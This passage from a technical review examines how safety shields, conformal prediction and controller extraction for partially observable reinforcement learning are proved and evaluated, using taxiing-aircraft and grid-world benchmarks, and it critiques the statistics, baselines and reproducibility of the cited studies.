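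The POMDP also draws each observation independently given the state, but real errors may be correlated. A smear on the lens could cause the same mistake in 20 consecutive images, which the model would treat as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on a simulated aircraft that must follow the center line of a taxiway. The model has 16 states and uses the measured errors of a real perception network. A support-based shield blocked almost every run from the start because no winning support existed. With the interval shield, the aircraft left the safe area in 25.5 percent of 20-step runs and got stuck without an allowed action in another 21.5 percent. With a shield based on a single estimate of the error rates, it left the safe area in 35.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 15.5 percent. The intervals made the aircraft safer, but not safe enough for a real airport.

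### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction changes the network's output from a single label to a set of labels. A user runs the network on separate labeled images and records how badly it misjudges each one. The method uses these errors to calculate how large the label sets must be to include the true label in, say, 95 percent of cases. The calculation works for any network and does not assume a particular distribution of errors.

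Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use these sets to restrict the agent's actions. For example, if the set contains both "left of the center line" and "on the center line", a cautious shield allows only actions that are safe in both positions. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set includes the true state with the chosen probability. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the total risk for existing shields, but only for agents that see the state perfectly.

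The guarantee for the sets requires the new images to be exchangeable with the earlier labeled ones, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent can violate this assumption through its own actions. Suppose 90 percent of the labeled images show an aircraft near the center line, where the sets are correct 99 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent show it near the edge, where they are correct only 60 percent of the time. Overall, the sets are correct about 95 percent of the time. If a new policy spends half its time near the edge, that average falls to about 80 percent, even though the network has not changed. Estimating the error rates separately for each state avoids this particular problem.

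A set based on a single image also leaves out information from the agent's memory. In the corridor, the set would have to include all four cells because they look the same, but an agent that remembers its moves can rule some of them out.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on the taxiing task, using the simulated perception data from the conformal study. At the settings with the fewest failures, the aircraft failed in 12.5 percent of runs with the conformal shield and 32 percent with the interval shield. However, it got stuck in 85.5 percent of runs with the conformal shield and 46 percent with the interval shield, which left 2 percent and 22 percent of runs completed safely. When they chose the settings that gave the most safe runs, the conformal shield completed 25 percent safely. The shield that tracked a single belief, which has no guarantee against errors in the estimated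 rates, completed 38 percent safely.

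## How the combined systems are evaluated

Most papers on combined systems report both theorems and frequencies from simulated runs. For the taxiing aircraft, the bound $(cg)^H$ for the shield is a theorem, and the failure rates with the same shield are simulated frequencies. If its assumptions hold, a theorem covers every run of the model, not just the simulated ones. But frequencies can describe things for which no theorem exists, such as how quickly an agent learns.

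### What each system proves

| System | Proved | Only sampled | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded deep reinforcement learning (Carr and colleagues, 2022) | The agent never enters a bad state, and a fair agent reaches the goal | Return, speed of learning, violations after removing the shield | Every possible transition |
| Split shields (Carr and colleagues, 2025) | No allowed action leads to a bad state | Return, success rate | Every possible transition and a division into submodels |
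| Shielded planning (*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*) | No bad state, if the particles include every state the agent might be in | Return, visits to unsafe states | Every possible transition and a simulator |
| Shields with risk budgets (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | The total risk stays within the limit | Return | The current state, and transition probabilities or valid intervals for them |
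| Interval shield (Scarbro and Mangal) | A minimum probability of staying safe for $H$ steps, at a chosen confidence | Rates of failure and of getting stuck | Transition probabilities and labeled images |
| Extraction by imitation (Carr, Jansen and Topcu) | The controller's value | The network's accuracy in predicting its training data | The complete POMDP |
| Lexpop (Hudák and colleagues) | The controller's value | The network's value | The complete POMDP |
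| Robust Lexpop (Hudák and colleagues) | The controller's lowest value in the family | The network's average on its training models | Every model in the family |
| RFPG (Galesloot and colleagues) | The controller's lowest value in the family | Nothing that the guarantee needs | Every model in the family |

The systems that prove the most about performance also require the most knowledge of the environment. A shield based on belief supports does not use probabilities, so it gives no guarantee about the reward. A policy's lowest value across a family of models is a lower bound on its performance in the real environment only if the family contains a correct model of that environment.

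### What a count of violations can show

A sound shield guarantees that there are no violations, so observing none, as Carr and colleagues did, adds nothing to the theorem. Counting violations can only reveal a wrong model or a programming error, such as a mask that blocks the wrong action. In these experiments it could reveal only a programming error, because the simulator and the shield came from the same Storm model.

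Counting violations is also a weak test of the code. If a bug caused a violation in one out of 100,000 episodes, a test of 5,000 episodes would expose it only about 5 percent of the time. In simulation, the program has access to the true state, so after every step it could check that this state belongs to the tracked belief support and that the shield had allowed the agent's action. This stricter test would catch many errors that never led to a violation during the run.

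Without a theorem, the count is the main evidence. Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the data do not rule out with 95 percent confidence is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 5,000 test episodes without a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 0.06 percent. The bound is 3 percent for 100 episodes and 26 percent for ten. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a violation. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, describe the same problem for highly reliable systems, whose failure probabilities can range from $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-20}$. Simulation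 becomes impractical for such rare events, while model checking works equally well however rare they are, as long as the model is small enough.

The bound also assumes a fixed policy. The policy keeps changing during training, so a count from training reflects an average over many policies, not the final one.

An average over several problems can also hide a bad result in one of them. Agents that gradually lost their shield committed an average of 5 violations per problem after learning, or about 30 across the six problems. If Carr and colleagues tested each problem for 5,000 episodes, the average rate is 0.1 percent. But all 30 violations could have occurred in a single problem, giving it a rate of 0.6 percent.

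A shield that tolerates some risk can be expected to allow a few violations. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground beside lava, with shields that blocked any action whose risk exceeded a threshold of 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The agents still slipped into the lava a few times, which is consistent with these thresholds. The thresholds apply to each action separately and do not limit the total number of accidents, so estimating how many to expect requires counting them.

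### Returns and learning curves

Carr and colleagues measured returns over ten episodes per evaluation. For an agent that succeeds 85 percent of the time, the success rate over ten episodes has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so results between 60 and 100 percent would be unremarkable. Their plots smooth each curve over five successive evaluations, which reduces the noise but combines results from five versions of the policy.

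To average the six problems in one curve, they rescaled the returns so that the best possible return is 1. A score of 0 means different things in different problems. In Refuel, an agent that never reaches the goal scores 0, but in Avoid, the agent that spent 100 steps in a corner and earned −100 scores 0.45, because the formula adds 1,000 to the return and divides by 2,000. An agent that reaches the goal in 45 percent of episodes and gets caught in the rest scores about the same. A success rate reported next to the return would distinguish these two agents, and the 2025 paper by Carr and colleagues includes one.

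The measured speed of learning depends on whether one counts episodes or steps. In Obstacle, a random agent lasts about 12 steps per episode without a shield and 47 with one. If both agents train for 5,000 episodes, the shielded agent initially collects almost four times as much experience per episode. If both train for 100,000 steps and continue to act at random, the unshielded agent gets about 8,300 episodes and the shielded one about 2,100. Evidence that the shield helps is more convincing if the benefit appears on both measures. Carr and colleagues found a benefit for REINFORCE, which they trained for a fixed number of episodes, and for some of the algorithms they trained for a fixed number of steps.

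Learning curves also leave out the time needed to compute the shield. This took less than three minutes for each of these six problems, so it hardly matters there, but computing the sub-shields for the largest version of Evade in the 2025 paper took 2.7 hours.

### Verified values and simulated values

A verified value has no sampling error, but it can have a numerical error. Many model checkers solve their equations by repeated approximation and stop when the values barely change, which can be far from the true solution. Suppose an agent reaches its goal with probability $10^{-7}$ at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It will eventually reach the goal with probability 1, but an algorithm that starts from 0 and stops when a round changes the value by less than $10^{-6}$ will return $10^{-7}$ after the first round.

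Sound algorithms avoid this by computing an upper and a lower bound and stopping only when the two are close. QComp, a competition for probabilistic verification tools, drew a similar distinction in 2020. Storm's results page lists one track for "ε-correct" results, which must lie within a stated error ε, and another for "often ε-correct" results. A paper that calls a value exact should therefore state the method and tolerance the model checker used.

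The value of a recurrent policy comes from simulation. Hudák and colleagues used at least 512 episodes per evaluation. At a success rate of 0.85, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{512}}\approx 0.016.$$

In evade-n17, the network had an average success rate of 0.85, and the three-node SIG controllers averaged 0.84. These averages combine several runs, and most evaluations contained over 2,000 episodes, so they are more precise than a single run of 512 episodes, where a gap of 0.01 could easily be noise. In drone-2-8-1, the network averaged 0.61 and the controllers 0.58. With 2,000 episodes per run, the sampling error in the network's average would be roughly 0.005, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the 0.03 gap.

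The simulation can also be biased. Hudák and colleagues stopped runs after about 600 steps and counted unfinished ones as failures, whereas Storm computes the probability of reaching the target with no time limit. A network that often needs more than 600 steps would look worse than it is, and the loss from extraction would look smaller than it is. As a check, they also simulated the extracted controllers and got results close to the verified values, which suggests that the time limit had little effect on the controllers' results. The same is probably true of the networks, since the controllers imitate them, but the check does not prove it.

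### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

A shielded agent benefits from a model that an ordinary learner does not have, so comparing the two measures the value of the model as well as the value of shielding. The test that gave an unshielded agent the belief support and the list of allowed actions is fairer, but it was run only on Obstacle.

The gray lines in the plots of Carr and colleagues show a baseline agent that picks at random among its available actions. A harder baseline is also available, because the solver that computes a reach-avoid shield already finds policies that reach the goal with probability one. An agent could follow one of these policies without any learning. Deep reinforcement learning is worth the effort only if it earns more reward than such a policy, for example by reaching the goal faster.

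Carr and colleagues' choice of hyperparameters, the settings that control training, may also have limited some agents' performance. They mostly used the defaults from the library's examples, with a learning rate of 0.03 for all five algorithms. Hudák and colleagues trained PPO with a learning rate of 0.00016, almost 190 times smaller. The best rate depends on the problem, but such a large difference makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm failed because it had no shield or because of its settings. Carr and colleagues did vary the learning rate and network width, but only for REINFORCE on Refuel and Obstacle.

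For DQN and DDQN, the paper lists a single hidden layer with no activation function, the nonlinear step that normally follows each layer. If this is accurate, the network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. Each state in the belief support would add a fixed amount to an action's estimated value, whatever other states were in the support. This limitation alone could explain why both algorithms did poorly even with a shield, though the paper suggests the cause was a lack of data.

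For Lexpop, the comparison on single models is cleaner than the one on families. Hudák and colleagues used the same training settings, apart from the rewards, for all seven single models. They enlarged two of them, intercept and evade, and took the other five unchanged from the collection published with SAYNT, the solver they compared against. Lexpop won on three of those five, so its advantage does not depend on the enlarged models. They also considered a newer solver for reachability problems, but its implementation could not handle their models, which were about 100 times larger than those in that solver's tests.

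They chose some settings separately for each family. The number of training rounds between searches for a worst model ranged from 25 to 150. Training on avoid-large started with 11 models instead of the usual 6 because this gave better results. The final scores come from the same families, so they may partly reflect this tuning. The competing method, RFPG, was limited to one memory node on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, the two families where it lost by the largest margins.

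Running each method with ten random seeds makes it possible to rule out luck in training, but some of the reported p-values look more precise than they are. Hudák and colleagues report a p-value of $7.1\times10^{-13}$ for several comparisons of ten runs with ten others. Even if all ten runs of one method beat all ten of the other, an exact permutation test could not give a p-value below $5.4\times10^{-6}$. The smaller figure comes from an approximation that is unreliable for p-values this small. The conclusion still holds in these cases, but it is less secure for Alergia's win over RFPG on avoid, where the p-value is 0.041. Three methods and seven families give 21 possible comparisons, so about one result at that level would occur by chance even if the methods were equally good.

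### Repeating the experiments

Hudák and colleagues could not run the earlier extraction system of Carr, Jansen and Topcu, a common problem in the field. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that papers on advanced verification problems often rely on research prototypes, few of which become stable tools. Lexpop should be easier for later researchers to run because its code, models and random seeds are public.

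Published computation times also need to be compared with care. For the six problems in their shielding study, Carr and colleagues list the same times, to the second, that Junges and colleagues measured on one core of a laptop. Carr and colleagues say they used a server with Xeon processors, so they probably took the times from the earlier paper. Three of these times reappear in the 2025 paper on split shields, so its comparison of single and split shields on the smallest problems may mix measurements from different machines.

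The list of models also contains errors. It lists the width of the Avoid grid as 100, although a model with the same number of states has a width of 6 in the earlier paper. It lists the width of Rocks as 6, but the number of states matches the version with width 4. These errors do not affect the theorem, but anyone who rebuilt the models from the printed parameters would get different ones.

An "out of time" entry depends on the time limit, which varies between papers. Junges and colleagues stopped after 15 minutes, Sheng and colleagues after an hour, and Carr and colleagues after almost 28 hours. The same algorithm may therefore run out of time on a model in one paper but solve it in another.

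### Shared benchmarks and competitions

Many of the verification papers use the same small set of problems, and there is a public collection of POMDP models in the PRISM language. Competitions have used this collection less. The 2019 and 2020 editions of QComp compared tools on 100 instances of basic problems, none of them POMDPs. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the 2023 edition added a category for POMDPs, but its experiments covered only three problems. PRISM, Storm and PAYNT each ran on a different problem because the organizers judged the tools' approaches too different to compare directly. No system that uses deep reinforcement learning took part in this category.

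The computation required rose quickly even in these small tests. PRISM approximates the continuous space of beliefs with a grid of selected points. On a maze of length 4, a finer grid generally gave tighter bounds, but above a resolution of 11 the program ran out of time or memory. PAYNT found much better controllers when they were allowed some memory, but it reached the one-hour limit for every controller with more than five nodes.

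QComp covers models with discrete states, while a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a group for random systems whose states include continuous quantities such as position or temperature. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate, 2025) describes this as the main difference between the two competitions. The report's abstract, which a university repository holds under the title *Stochastic Models* (2025), lists three new tools and a new benchmark based on a water distribution network. Such models are closer to physical control problems than grid models are.

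For shielded learning, Pranger and Könighofer offer a shared set of environments called MiniGridSafe. A user designs a grid with slippery tiles or moving opponents, and the library generates a matching PRISM model. The training environment and the verified model agree by construction, which removes one source of error but also means that tests in MiniGridSafe cannot show what happens when the model is wrong. The shields require the agent to see the state, so the library does not yet provide a common test for POMDPs.

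### From grid worlds to robots

Grid worlds are useful for research because a person can see why an agent failed, and a model checker can often compute the right answer for comparison. They also isolate the difficulty of acting on incomplete information. But they replace continuous motion with jumps between cells, and someone has to decide in advance how far a robot can slip. Whether a shield protects a real robot depends on the accuracy of that limit, which tests on the grid don't check.

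Models of communication protocols are more realistic in that a protocol already works in discrete steps, so a finite model can describe its rules accurately. The modeled traffic is less certain, because the model has to assign probabilities to message arrivals and limit the number of users.

Deep reinforcement learning can handle much more complex tasks when the policy doesn't have to be formally verified. In *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, Wang and Chen (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. The policy received only one-third to two-thirds of the state variables, along with a fixed number of past observations. It performed about as well as the best policies given the full state, and it coped with changes in the mass of body parts.

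Verifying such a policy with the methods in this report would require a finite model of the body. If ten numbers were enough to describe its posture and each had only ten possible values, the model would have 10 billion states, about 19,000 times as many as the largest single model in Lexpop's tests. Dividing the possible postures into cells would also introduce errors that the proof would have to account for.

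Some studies model one part of the problem more realistically. The taxiing model of Scarbro and Mangal uses the errors of a real perception network. The shield in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* can adapt to what other moving agents do, because the program computes a new winning region for each of the next $H$ steps before every move.

Sensors also change after deployment, as their calibration drifts or their parts wear out. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* computes how much deviation a finished policy can tolerate, and can allow for deviations that depend on the full history. For a finite-state controller, the paper proves that considering deviations that depend on the current memory node is enough, which makes the calculation practical. An engineer could compare this tolerance with measurements of the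 actual sensor, which a verified value alone does not allow.
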